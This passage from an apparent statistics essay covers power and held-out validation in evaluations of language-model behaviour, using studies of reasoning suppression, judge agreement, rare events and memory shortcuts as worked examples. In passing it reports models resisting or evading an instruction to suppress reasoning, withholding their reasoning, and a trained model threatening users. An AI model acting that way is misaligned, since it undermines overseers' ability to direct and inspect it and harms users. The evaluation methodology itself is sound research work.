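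Jalal-Kamali's main results use all 100 items, and the held-out analysis is a robustness check. The split was also not random. According to an earlier version of the paper, the 80 held-out items were written after the labels were frozen. An author who knows the labels may write prompts that produce clearer examples of them, so a difference between the two groups of items could come from the prompts, from overfitting, or from both.

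### Power with 20, 50, 80 and 100 items

The study includes a power calculation for a behaviour that one model shows on 30% of items and another never shows. It uses a threshold of α = 0.001 to represent the correction for many tests. All discordant pairs then go in the same direction. Ten of them give a p-value of 0.00195 and eleven give 0.00098, so the result needs at least eleven. The power with n items is the probability of getting them:

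$$\text{power}(n) = \sum_{k=11}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{\,n-k}$$

With 20 items, only six discordant pairs are expected and the power is 1.7%. With 50 items, the power is 92%, as the paper states. The table also includes two smaller effects and the 80 items of the held-out analysis.

| True rates in the two models | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 80 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 0% | 1.7% | 92% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
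| 15% and 0% | under 0.1% | 12% | 67% | 90% |
| 10% and 0% | under 0.1% | 1% | 17% | 42% |

Leaving out 20 items makes almost no difference to the power for the 30-point effect, but it matters for the smaller ones.

The threshold of 0.001 proved stricter than necessary. With 124 of 330 tests significant, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff was 0.05 × 124/330, or 0.019. Seven discordant pairs in the same direction are enough to meet it. At that cutoff, the power to detect a difference between rates of 10% and 0% is 88% with 100 items. It is 70% with 80 items, where the cutoff is slightly lower but still requires seven pairs.

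Power is much lower when both models show the behaviour, so a power calculation for 30% against 0% is a poor guide to such comparisons. On the base reasoning-suppression items, Opus received the refusal-override label on 39% of items and GPT-5 on 24%. If the two models' labels were independent, about 44% of the pairs would be discordant. The power to detect a true 15-point gap would then be about 48% with 100 items and 37% with 80, even at the more lenient cutoff.

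### Twelve comparisons lose significance

On the 80 held-out items, the number of significant comparisons fell from 124 to 112, and 11 of the 12 lost comparisons were in reasoning-suppression. Rates differed by at most 4.2 points between the full sample and the held-out items. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the held-out analysis lost statistical power but that the findings were unaffected.

A loss of power could explain why the 12 comparisons lost significance. If the 20 excluded items were a random draw, then by the normal approximation, a comparison with an uncorrected p-value of 0.01 on the full sample would have about a 42% chance of staying significant on the other 80. The chance would be 89% for a p-value of 0.001 and 99% for 0.0001. An earlier version of the paper counted nine comparisons that lost significance, all in reasoning-suppression, with corrected p-values between 0.005 and 0.045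 on the full sample. Results this close to the threshold can easily become nonsignificant when a fifth of the items are removed.

The lost comparisons are also not independent. On the steered reasoning-suppression items, Opus received the refusal-override label eight times, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama never did. Comparing Opus with each of these models gives eight discordant pairs and an uncorrected p-value of 0.008, which is significant on the full sample. Each comparison stays significant only if at least seven of its eight pairs are among the held-out items. With a random split, that would happen about half the time, and the three comparisons would pass or fail together because they depend on the same eight Opus responses. A few items could therefore account for several of the 12 losses.

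### A small change in the rates can hide a large gap

The argument that the findings were unaffected relies mainly on the stability of the rates. But the full sample contains the 80 held-out items, so its rates cannot differ much from the held-out rates. Let r₂₀ be a label's rate on the first 20 items, r₈₀ its rate on the other 80, and r₁₀₀ its rate on all 100. Then

$$r_{100} = 0.2\,r_{20} + 0.8\,r_{80}$$

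$$r_{100} - r_{80} = 0.2\,(r_{20} - r_{80})$$

$$r_{20} - r_{80} = 5\,(r_{100} - r_{80})$$

A change of 4.2 points between the full sample and the held-out items therefore means a gap of 21 points between the first 20 items and the rest. For example, if a label applies to 7 of the first 20 responses (35%) and 11 of the other 80 (13.75%), its full-sample rate is 18%, only 4.25 points above the held-out rate.

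A gap of 21 points is not good evidence of overfitting, either. If the true rate p is the same in both groups of items, the gap has a standard error of √(p(1 − p))/4, which is 7.5 points for a rate of 10% and 12.5 points for 50%. About 45 of the published rates lie between 10% and 90%, and with that many, chance alone would often produce at least one gap this large.

The comparison between the 20 items and the 80 also has low power. For a label with a rate of about 25%, the minimum detectable effect is roughly 30 percentage points. Overfitting that raised the rate by 10 or 15 points in the first 20 items would usually go unnoticed. The results are consistent with Jalal-Kamali's conclusion, but also with moderate overfitting.

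The paper also argues that the labels were not overfitted to the first 20 items, because the judges agreed at least as well on the held-out items in all three categories. Overfitted labels should have produced better agreement on the first 20. This is reasonable evidence, though it is weaker if the author wrote the later prompts with the labels in mind. A more direct check would be to calculate the difference between the models in each of the 12 lost comparisons, separately for the first 20 items and the other 80. The study's code and data are public, so another researcher could do this, although each estimate from 20 items would be very imprecise.

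### Resistance in the first 20 items

The published totals are enough to make the comparison for one claim. While writing the labels from the first 20 items, the author noticed that Opus and GPT-5 sometimes resisted the suppression instruction, and decided before the main data collection to compare these two models with the other four. The hypothesis therefore came from the same 20 items as the labels.

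On all 100 steered items, Opus resisted 25 times and GPT-5 21 times, for a total of 46 in 200 responses. They resisted in 33 of 160 responses on the held-out items, which leaves 13 of 40 on the first 20 items.

| Steered reasoning-suppression items | Opus and GPT-5 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 (full-sample) | 46 of 200 (23.0%) | 1 of 400 (0.3%) |
| Other 80 (held-out) | 33 of 160 (20.6%) | 1 of 320 (0.3%) |
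| First 20 (in-sample) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |

The in-sample rate is 11.9 points higher than the held-out rate, although the full-sample rate is only 2.4 points higher. Overfitting would produce a gap in this direction, but the 11.9-point estimate is very uncertain. If all the responses are independent, a 95% interval based on Wilson's method runs from about −2 to 28 points, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.14. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because both models answered the same items and may have resisted on the same ones.

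The claim does not depend on the first 20 items, because the difference between the two groups of models has a p-value of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the held-out items alone. Overlap between the models' items makes this p-value too small, but no plausible adjustment would change the conclusion. The best estimate of how often Opus and GPT-5 resist is the held-out rate of 20.6%.

### Which headline figures are held-out

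Most of the study's prominent figures are full-sample estimates. In the best-known result, GPT-5 answered but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 steered items, compared with 0 of 500 for the other models. This result needs no re-analysis, because the full-sample counts imply that GPT-5 did so on at least 79 of the 80 held-out items and the other models on none of their 400.

The author wrote the label from GPT-5's responses and acknowledges that this partly explains the very high rate. Holding out items does not address this concern. The held-out items were tested on the same six models, so they cannot show whether a label written around another model's phrasing would have produced an equally sharp contrast.

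The claim that Opus and GPT-5 resist in different ways is less secure. On all 100 items, Opus complied while challenging the instruction 17 times and GPT-5 did so 5 times. The corrected p-value was 0.022, so the uncorrected value is at most 0.008. If it is close to that limit, the difference had only about an even chance of staying significant on the 80 held-out items.

The study also uses "held-out" in a second sense. In an experiment on Llama's internal activations, the author identified a direction associated with asking for clarification instead of answering, a behaviour the study labels "derail". Pushing the model along this direction raised the derail rate from 0% to 86% across the range of strengths tested. The author computed the direction from 50 of the 100 base values-conflict items and tested it on the other 50. Those 50 were held out from computing the direction, but around ten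 of them were probably among the 20 items the author read when writing the derail label.

### Judge agreement limits power

The judges also agreed least on the reasoning-suppression category. The study measures agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Items and distinction | κ |
|---|---|
| Reasoning-elicitation, steered | 0.912 |
| Values-conflict, steered | 0.893 |
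| Reasoning-suppression, steered: resistance or compliance | 0.900 |
| Reasoning-suppression, steered: which kind of resistance | 0.812 |
| Reasoning-suppression, steered: which kind of compliance | 0.406 |
| Reasoning-suppression, base: all labels | 0.338 |

Errors in the labels reduce power by making differences between models look smaller. Suppose the judges apply a label to a share TPR of the responses that deserve it (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of those that do not (the false-positive rate). If these rates are the same for both models, then

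$$\text{observed difference} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true difference}$$

With a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14 points. If the share of discordant pairs stays the same, the study needs about twice as many items to detect it with the same power.

Researchers can correct the estimate by dividing the observed difference by TPR − FPR, but this does not recover the lost power, because it increases the standard error by the same factor. The two rates are also uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that such corrections are sensitive to noise in the estimated rates, particularly when there is little data to calibrate the judges.

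The κ values probably overstate the noise in the final labels, since each label combines five judgments. If each judge is right 80% of the time on a yes/no question and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But the errors are not fully independent, because each judging prompt included a description of what the item was meant to test. In a control experiment on 216 responses, the judges reproduced 96.3% of the original labels when given the same prompt again, and 86.6% when the description was removed. The difference was largest in reasoning-suppression, at 16.7 points. All the judges saw the same description, so it could push them towards the same mistake while leaving κ high.

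Poor agreement between the judges may therefore have contributed to the 11 losses in reasoning-suppression, along with the modest size of many differences in that category. Poor agreement matters most for comparisons between kinds of compliance and for the base items. The resistance claims use distinctions on which the judges agreed well.

Human labels could help to separate these explanations. Jalal-Kamali did not collect any because human annotators in a comparable study agreed with one another only at a κ of 0.49 to 0.54. Even imperfect human labels can help check for errors that the judges share, and they can be combined with the judges' labels to gain power. In simulations by Arawjo, adding a model judge to a limited set of human labels became worthwhile when the squared correlation between judge and human labels reached 0.4, which increased the effective sample size by about 1.5 times.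 Agreement among the judges is not a substitute for this correlation, because judges can agree with one another and still differ from people.

A researcher who has only model judges can use coarser labels instead. The five labels for steered reasoning-suppression items have a κ of 0.592, compared with 0.900 when they are merged into resistance and compliance. Merging labels loses detail, and she has to decide on it before opening the confirmation set. She can first measure agreement on the exploration items and keep only the distinctions the judges make reliably.

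## When the behaviour rarely occurs in the baseline condition

Even with perfect labels, a study can lack power because the behaviour rarely occurs. Suppose a developer changes the model in the 100-prompt example so that it never endorses a false claim. The researcher puts the same prompts to the model before and after the change. Each endorsement of a false claim by the original model is a baseline event. Since the changed model endorses no false claims, every baseline event produces a discordant pair in the same direction, and there are no others.

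### The minimum of six events

Six discordant pairs in the same direction are the fewest that can be significant in McNemar's exact test, so the researcher needs at least six baseline events to show a reduction. With four, even a change that removes all of them gives p = 0.125.

If the true baseline rate is b, the power is the probability that n prompts produce at least six events:

$$\text{power}(n, b) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{n}{k}\,b^k\,(1-b)^{n-k}$$

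For 80 prompts and a baseline rate of 5%, the probabilities of zero, one, two, three, four and five events are 1.7%, 7.0%, 14.5%, 19.8%, 20.0% and 16.0%. These add up to 79%, so the power, which is the probability of six or more events, is 21%.

| Baseline rate | Power, n = 80 | Power, n = 100 | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 394 |
| 5% | 21% | 38% | 157 |
| 10% | 82% | 94% | 78 |

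In every row, 80% power requires about eight expected baseline events. These figures are for a change that prevents the behaviour every time. If a change only halves the rate and causes no new endorsements, half the baseline events become discordant pairs, so the researcher needs about twice as many items.

The normal approximation for the minimum detectable effect does not show this limit. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* applies the approximation to comparisons on 200 items in which as few as 2.5% of the pairs are discordant. That is five discordant pairs, and a two-sided exact test on five pairs cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however they split.

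Confidence intervals can also be misleading. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), a bootstrap interval for one comparison excluded zero, but the exact p-value was 0.0625, the value for five discordant pairs that all go in the same direction. Readers can check such cases by recomputing the tests if a study reports its discordant counts. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals by models that accept images, reports both counts for every comparison for this reason.

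*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) counted how often a model's numerical answer matched a number in the prompt. With one prompt format and a response scale up to 100, this happened in 7 of 128 answers, only one event more than the minimum. On scales up to 13 or 15 it never happened, because the smallest number in the prompts was 22 and the model could not answer that high. The change of scale therefore removed the behaviour completely by design, as in the constructed case.

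The study reports a p-value of 0.0116 after Holm's correction. If the 128 answers on each scale are paired, an exact McNemar test would give 0.0156 before any correction, so the study must have used a less conservative test. A randomly chosen held-out set of 102 of the 128 items would include at least six of the seven events only 57% of the time.

### Less conservative tests

A one-sided test lowers the minimum to five events, if the researcher fixed the direction in advance. So does the mid-p version of the two-sided test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. If all d pairs go in the same direction, the mid-p value is 0.5^d, or 0.031 for five pairs. With 80 prompts and a 5% baseline rate, either test raises the power from 21% to 37%.

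Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever using the exact test. They calculated false positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and event rates. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's rate averaged 0.9%, far below the nominal 5%. The mid-p test is not guaranteed to keep its rate at or below 5%, but it did so in every combination.

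They also found that the false positive rate of the ordinary McNemar test, which relies on a normal approximation, exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The test gives p = 0.046 when all four discordant pairs go in the same direction, although chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. A researcher who switched to this test after counting four events would be choosing the test by its result.

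### Increases are easier to detect than reductions

The test has equal power to detect a change between two rates in either direction. On 80 prompts, it has 82% power to detect an increase from 0% to 10% or a reduction from 10% to 0%. However, a behaviour with a baseline rate of 2% can rise by up to 98 points but fall by at most 2, and the test has 0.5% power to detect even its complete removal.

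A low baseline also makes an increase of a given size easier to detect, because few pairs can go in the opposite direction. If a rate rises from 40% to 50% and the outcomes before and after are independent, half the pairs are discordant, and a test on 80 prompts has only about 20% power to detect the same 10-point increase.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) benefits from this asymmetry because it looks for training datasets that cause unwanted behaviours, and so needs to detect increases. Before the additional training, one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had average scores below 0.06 on every behaviour but one, and exactly zero on two, including threatening the user. The same baseline would be nearly useless for testing whether a dataset reduced those behaviours.

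A baseline of zero can make increases too easy to find. The study compared each trained model's score with the upper end of a bootstrap interval for the untrained model. When every baseline answer scores zero, the upper end is also zero, so a single non-zero answer would put the trained model's score above it. One stage of the study therefore also required at least three answers with non-zero scores.

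Reductions are easy to confirm when the behaviour is common. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on Llama's activations, the model asked for clarification on 20 of 50 test items without any intervention. Pushing its activations in the opposite direction eliminated the behaviour, and the 20 discordant pairs gave p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. GPT-5 complied while challenging the suppression instruction on only 5 of 100 items, so a change that eliminated this behaviour would give p = 0.0625 at best, even on the full sample.

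A percentage alone doesn't show how few events it is based on. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 60% of 20 flawed problems about beams with one prompt and 40% with another. The 20-point difference came from four problems that it rejected only with the first prompt, so p was 0.12.

### Corrections for several claims

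Correcting for multiple tests raises the minimum number of events. The table gives the number needed to pass Holm's first threshold and the power to confirm the complete removal of a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time at baseline.

| Claims tested | Threshold | Events needed | Power, n = 80 | Power, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 82% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 8 | 55% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 9 | 41% | 68% |
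| 20 | 0.0025 | 10 | 28% | 55% |

With a 5% baseline rate and four claims, power on 80 prompts is below 5%. Small counts also make corrected results sensitive to the split, which probably helps explain why 11 suppression comparisons lost significance in Jalal-Kamali's study.

The researcher can recover some of this loss with a method Robert Tarone proposed in 1990. A claim with three discordant pairs cannot have a p-value below 0.25, so it cannot become a false positive at the 5% level and need not count towards the correction. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) uses this argument to discard large numbers of untestable patterns.

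For example, suppose the researcher tests ten behaviours, of which three have at least seven discordant pairs and seven have at most four. Tarone's method uses the smallest number k such that at most k claims could reach 0.05/k. Here k is 3, so the threshold is 0.0167 instead of 0.005. Seven discordant pairs are then enough if they all go in the same direction, whereas a threshold of 0.005 would require nine. She may exclude a claim based on its total number of discordant pairs, but not on their direction.

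Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, improve on Tarone's method by using every p-value that each test could produce, not only the smallest. Their method confirms every claim that Tarone's does and still controls the chance of even one false positive. They also give a version of Holm's correction and free software for it.

### When no events occur at all

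The researcher may never see the behaviour. If its true rate is 2%, she needs 149 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table below gives the chance for smaller samples.

After zero events in n independent items, the exact 95% upper limit on the true rate is the rate at which a count of zero would have a probability of 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

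If the behaviour never occurs in n baseline prompts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 3/n. For 80 prompts, this is 3.75%, which is lower than the 4.6% from Wilson's two-sided interval because the rule of three gives a one-sided limit.

| Items | Chance of seeing a 2% behaviour | Exact upper limit after zero events | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
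| 80 | 80% | 3.7% | 3.75% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6 instead of 3, and the limit for 80 prompts is 5.6%.

Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that nobody has observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for them. The same check applies when a model grades answers. If the grader detects only 80% of false endorsements, zero detected events in 80 prompts gives an upper limit of 4.6% on the true rate, compared with 3.7% if it detects all of them.

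In the constructed case, the researcher can therefore say that the changed model endorses false claims on fewer than 3.7% of such prompts. This does not show that the change reduced the rate, because the original rate may also have been below 3.7%. With four baseline events in 80 prompts, Wilson's interval for the original rate runs from 2.0% to 12.2%.

A count of zero can force researchers to change their plans. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planned to repeat an experiment with an agent from a second vendor. In the pilot, the failure under study, which the paper calls collapse, occurred in none of that agent's 120 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the upper limit on its collapse rate was 2.5%. The researchers dropped the agent under a preregistered rule, which halved the experiment and left open whether the result held for an independent model.

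### Adding items

The most direct remedy is to add prompts until about eight baseline events are expected. This is practical at a baseline rate of 5%, but the number of prompts needed rises quickly at lower rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 unpaired prompts in each condition. With paired prompts, about 1,600 would be enough in the best case, where the change prevents half the events and causes none.

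A study can count its discordant pairs before deciding whether to add items. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested memory in models that control robots, registered a minimum of eight discordant pairs for its main comparison. The study would have expanded from 400 simulated runs to 600 if a comparison had fallen short. The two comparisons had 12 and 8 pairs, so the study stayed at 400. Neither comparison was significant, because the pairs went in both directions. Expanding on this basis does not bias the test, because the number of discordant pairs gives no information about their direction under the null hypothesis.

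*Qistas* increased its test of unequal refusals from 30 to 50 pairs of prompts at the planning stage. If the model refuses only one prompt in 30% of pairs, 30 pairs would give only nine of these discordant pairs, while 50 should give 15. With 15, the test can detect a true split of 84:16 among discordant pairs with 80% power, compared with 91:9 for nine. With only six, the split would have to be 96:4 to reach the same power.

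A large record of answers from the original model can also help. If thousands of earlier answers show a rate of 5%, an unchanged model would produce zero events in 80 new prompts only 1.7% of the time, so a count of zero is good evidence that the rate fell. This comparison is valid only if the earlier prompts came from the same source as the new ones and the same grader judged both sets of answers.

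### Several answers per prompt

Asking the model each prompt several times increases power if the behaviour is sporadic. Suppose every prompt has a 5% chance of producing a false endorsement each time it is asked. If each prompt is asked five times, the chance that it produces at least one false endorsement is 23%, so about 18 of the 80 prompts would do so in the baseline condition and the power would be over 99%. But if 5% of the prompts always produce a false endorsement and the others never do, the extra answers add no information and the power stays at 21%.

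The rule for combining answers also affects the measured rate. *Qistas* collects three answers per prompt and counts a refusal only if it occurs in at least two. This removes occasional errors, but a behaviour with a 5% chance of occurring in each answer would be counted on only 0.7% of prompts. Counting a prompt if the behaviour occurs in any answer raises the rate, but it also changes the claim from how often the model misbehaves to how many prompts can make it misbehave.

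Kaur gives an example from the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but does not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts, from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response.

Collecting several answers per prompt makes each prompt's label more reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and recorded whether the model refused. A single answer agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers agreed with it for 95%. The 7.5% error rate for single answers is higher than the baseline rate in the constructed case, so using single answers could easily obscure a rare but consistent behaviour.

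The upper limit after zero events still depends mainly on the number of distinct items. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation procedure for false alarms on 20 components and found none, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under different conditions gives 0 of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper uses the 13.9% limit for its main claim and treats the count of 54 as descriptive.

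### Choosing the prompts by outcome

If the researcher has baseline outcomes for all 100 prompts before she splits them, she can divide the events between the two sets in proportion to their size. With eight baseline events, a random split leaves at least six in the 80 held-out prompts about 80% of the time, and a proportional split always does. She needs someone else, or a program, to record the outcomes so that she does not read the held-out answers. A proportional split cannot help if the full sample has fewer than six events.

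Moving all the events into the confirmation set would give more power but could create a false effect. Suppose again that every prompt has a 5% chance of producing an endorsement each time it is run, and the researcher holds out eight prompts because each produced one. If she runs them again on the unchanged model, she should expect 0.4 endorsements. Comparing the new answers with the old would usually show a large reduction, and a fall from eight to zero would give p = 0.008. She can avoid this error by collecting new baseline answers for the selected prompts.

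She can also write prompts that elicit the behaviour more often. If the baseline rate is 20%, only 40 prompts give 84% power to detect complete removal of the behaviour. However, results on those prompts may not predict how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, or whether the change prevents it there. Kaur compared two collections of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that prompts within each collection were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison did not include a separate sample of real attacks, which the harmful prompts may resemble more closely.

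When the studied event comes from the environment, the researcher can force it to happen. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how three small models explain a tool failure that occurs with a set probability, as low as 1 in 10,000. No failure occurred in 90 of the study's 240 combinations of model, condition and failure rate. Mao recognised that this was because there were too few trials and ran a second experiment with a guaranteed failure, which produced 72 usable combinations. The second experiment shows how the models respond to a failure, but not how often failures would occur.

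### Graded scores

A graded score may reveal changes that a yes/no label misses. If the researcher rates endorsements from 0 to 10, a fall from 4 to 1 counts even if a yes/no label would have marked both answers "no". The usual exact test for such scores flips the sign of each prompt's difference at random, and it also can't reach the 5% level unless at least six prompts have a non-zero difference. How much grading helps therefore depends on how many answers show a mild form of the behaviour. For two behaviours in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, every baseline answer scored zero, so grading added no variation.

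Lowering the threshold for a yes/no label has a similar effect. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate and so makes a smaller sample informative. Using a scale or a lower threshold also changes the claim being tested, because a model can give fewer mildly agreeable answers while endorsing just as many false claims outright. The researcher has to choose the scale or threshold on the exploration set, before seeing the held-out results.

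### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis gives a usable interval at any count, but with so few events the interval depends heavily on the prior, which is the assumption about which rates are plausible before seeing the data. For zero events in 80 prompts, the 95% upper limit is 3.6% with a uniform prior and 2.4% with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice that puts more weight on rates near zero.

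Conclusions about the effect of the change depend more on the prior. Suppose the researcher observes four events in the baseline model and none in the changed model, and starts with a uniform prior for the share of discordant pairs that are reductions. The probability that the change reduces endorsements is then 97%. If she instead starts with a 50% probability that the change has no effect, and a uniform prior otherwise, the probability that it has no effect is still 24% after she sees the data.

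A researcher can avoid choosing a prior by reporting how strongly the data favour one specific rate over another. For example, zero endorsements in 80 answers are 27 times as likely at a true rate of 1% as at 5%. Lower rates are hard to tell apart even with a large sample. Going by Kaur's figures, zero events in 520 answers are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

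## An audit of 995 names in which one effect was not confirmed

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, studied whether a language model that labels a text fills gaps with what it remembers about a famous name. Their main tests had a baseline of zero, which makes an increase easy to detect, and their confirmation set was almost nine times as large as Jalal-Kamali's. Still, one effect, on a noisier outcome, was not confirmed.

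Wang and Song took 995 public figures from the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia and gave each up to four control names, including a synthetic name that matches the figure's region and gender. In the main test, a model reads a short text about someone who has, for example, joined a choir, and labels the person's occupation, age bracket and country. The text mentions none of these, so the only valid label is "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer after reading that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Wang and Song call this a memory shortcut, because the label is true of the singer but the text does not support it. The effect is the shortcut rate with the famous name minus the rate with the synthetic name in the same text.

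In another experiment, the models read short notes about applicants and rated their suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10. Some notes described only hobbies. The applicant had a neutral name, a famous name, or a neutral name with a sentence about once meeting a famous person at an airport. Wang and Song ran both experiments on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

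### The split and the locked plan

Each figure forms a cluster with its control names. Before collecting any answers, Wang and Song put 300 clusters in the exploration set and 695 in the confirmation set, balancing the two sets on how often and how steadily people look up the figures. They searched the exploration set for patterns and fixed ten comparisons per model, predicting an increase, a decrease or no effect for each. They then archived a cryptographic hash of the plan. Anyone can use the hash to check that the plan has not changed, but it shows when they wrote the plan only if a dated record of the hash exists elsewhere. They then ran all 30 tests on the confirmation set in a single pass.

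The intervals come from a cluster bootstrap. A program draws clusters at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, then recalculates the effect. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole clusters keeps each famous name with its controls and avoids treating several answers about one figure as independent.

Wang and Song applied Holm's correction, and the published p-values are consistent with a single correction over all 30 tests. Nine tests had corrected p-values below 0.001, so that correction would multiply the next two smallest p-values by 21 and 20. The corrected values for those two tests, 0.042 and 0.140, therefore correspond to about 0.002 and 0.007 before correction.

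### Effects in both parts of the sample

The effects on labels in the table are in percentage points, and the effects on ratings are in points on the model's scale.

| Effect | Exploration | Held-out (95% interval) | Holm p | Full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, occupation shortcuts | 18.6 | 16.3 (13.4 to 19.1) | < 0.001 | 17.0 |
| GPT, age shortcuts | 17.7 | 13.8 (11.0 to 16.7) | < 0.001 | 14.9 |
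| GPT, country shortcuts | 8.1 | 6.2 (4.5 to 8.1) | < 0.001 | 6.8 |
| GPT, extra occupation shortcuts under a threat of removal | 8.9 | 8.7 (5.1 to 12.4) | < 0.001 | 8.7 |
| GPT, extra occupation shortcuts with a bonus for specific labels | 8.2 | 14.2 (10.5 to 18.0) | < 0.001 | 12.4 |
| GPT, leadership rating, famous name | 0.363 | 0.152 (0.045 to 0.262) | 0.140 | 0.216 |
| GPT, leadership rating, airport meeting | 0.283 | 0.149 (0.055 to 0.244) | 0.042 | 0.190 |
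| GPT, income bracket (0 to 3), airport meeting | 0.132 | 0.145 (0.102 to 0.187) | < 0.001 | 0.141 |
| Gemini, leadership rating, famous name | 0.250 | 0.298 (0.222 to 0.373) | < 0.001 | 0.283 |

GPT never took a shortcut with a synthetic name under the standard instructions. With famous names, the published results imply 163 occupation shortcuts among 961 figures, including about 109 among the roughly 670 held-out figures. Eleven events, all in the same direction, would have been enough for McNemar's test to pass even Holm's first threshold of 0.05/30. The design therefore had about 80% power to confirm a true shortcut rate of only 2%.

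Two further tests of GPT examined safeguards, one a reminder that the person may only share a famous name and the other a mask that replaces the name. Both eliminated the shortcuts. The synthetic names had produced no shortcuts either, so the estimated reduction in each test is the occupation effect with its sign reversed, −16.3 points. Ten predicted increases or decreases passed the held-out test, but three of them share this estimate.

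### Why selected effects shrink

The effects that a researcher selects for confirmation look large partly because of chance errors in their favour. The held-out estimate has a new error that averages zero, so it tends to be smaller than the original estimate.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative overestimate among significant results grows as power falls. Let θ be the true effect in standard errors and c the threshold in the same units. Ignoring the rare significant results in the wrong direction, the average significant estimate exceeds the true effect by

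$$\frac{\phi(c-\theta)}{1-\Phi(c-\theta)} \text{ standard errors}$$

For occupation shortcuts, the true effect was probably more than seven times the standard error, even in the exploration set. Almost any sample would have revealed it, so selecting for significance barely inflated the estimate. The leadership ratings were much noisier. The held-out interval for the famous-name effect implies a standard error of about 0.055 points with 695 clusters, which would rise to about 0.084 with the exploration set's 300. If the true effect is 0.15 points, a test on the exploration set has 43% power, and the estimates that reach significance average 0.23 points, about 50% too high.

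The actual exploration estimate was even higher, at 0.363. Wang and Song compared ratings across many combinations of names, notes and models, which made a large chance error more likely. Both of GPT's leadership effects are also calculated by subtracting the same ratings of neutral applicants. If those ratings happened to be low in the exploration set, both effects would be overestimated there, which may be why both fell by about half in the confirmation set.

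Selection does not make every effect shrink. The effects of the bonus, of the famous name on Gemini's ratings and of the meeting on income were all larger in the confirmation set.

A researcher can correct for selection before the held-out test by shrinking the exploration estimate. In van Zwet and Cator's model, true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the best estimate is the observed one multiplied by τ²/(τ² + se²), where se is its standard error. If τ and se are both 0.084 points, the factor is one half and 0.363 becomes 0.18. The result depends heavily on τ, which a researcher has to base on earlier studies of similar effects.

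### Planning power from an exploration estimate

The power of the held-out test depends heavily on the estimate used to plan it. The table gives the power for three possible true effects, calculated from the published figures with a standard error of 0.055. The corrected threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which applied when the famous-name effect was tested.

| True effect on leadership rating | Power at the corrected threshold | Power for a single test at 5% |
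|---|---|---|
| 0.363 (exploration estimate) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.182 (half of it) | 61% | 91% |
| 0.150 (close to the held-out estimate) | 38% | 78% |

The minimum detectable effect at this threshold was about 0.21 points. If the true effect was 0.15 points, the test was more likely to fail than to succeed, though a researcher who trusted the exploration estimate would have been certain it would succeed.

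Micheloud and Held (2020), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, criticise the common practice of treating an earlier estimate as the true effect. They recommend predictive power, which averages the power over the range of true effects that the earlier result makes plausible. If t is the earlier estimate in standard errors, r the new sample size divided by the old one, and z the critical value, then

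$$\text{predictive power} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{r}\,t - z}{\sqrt{r+1}}\right)$$

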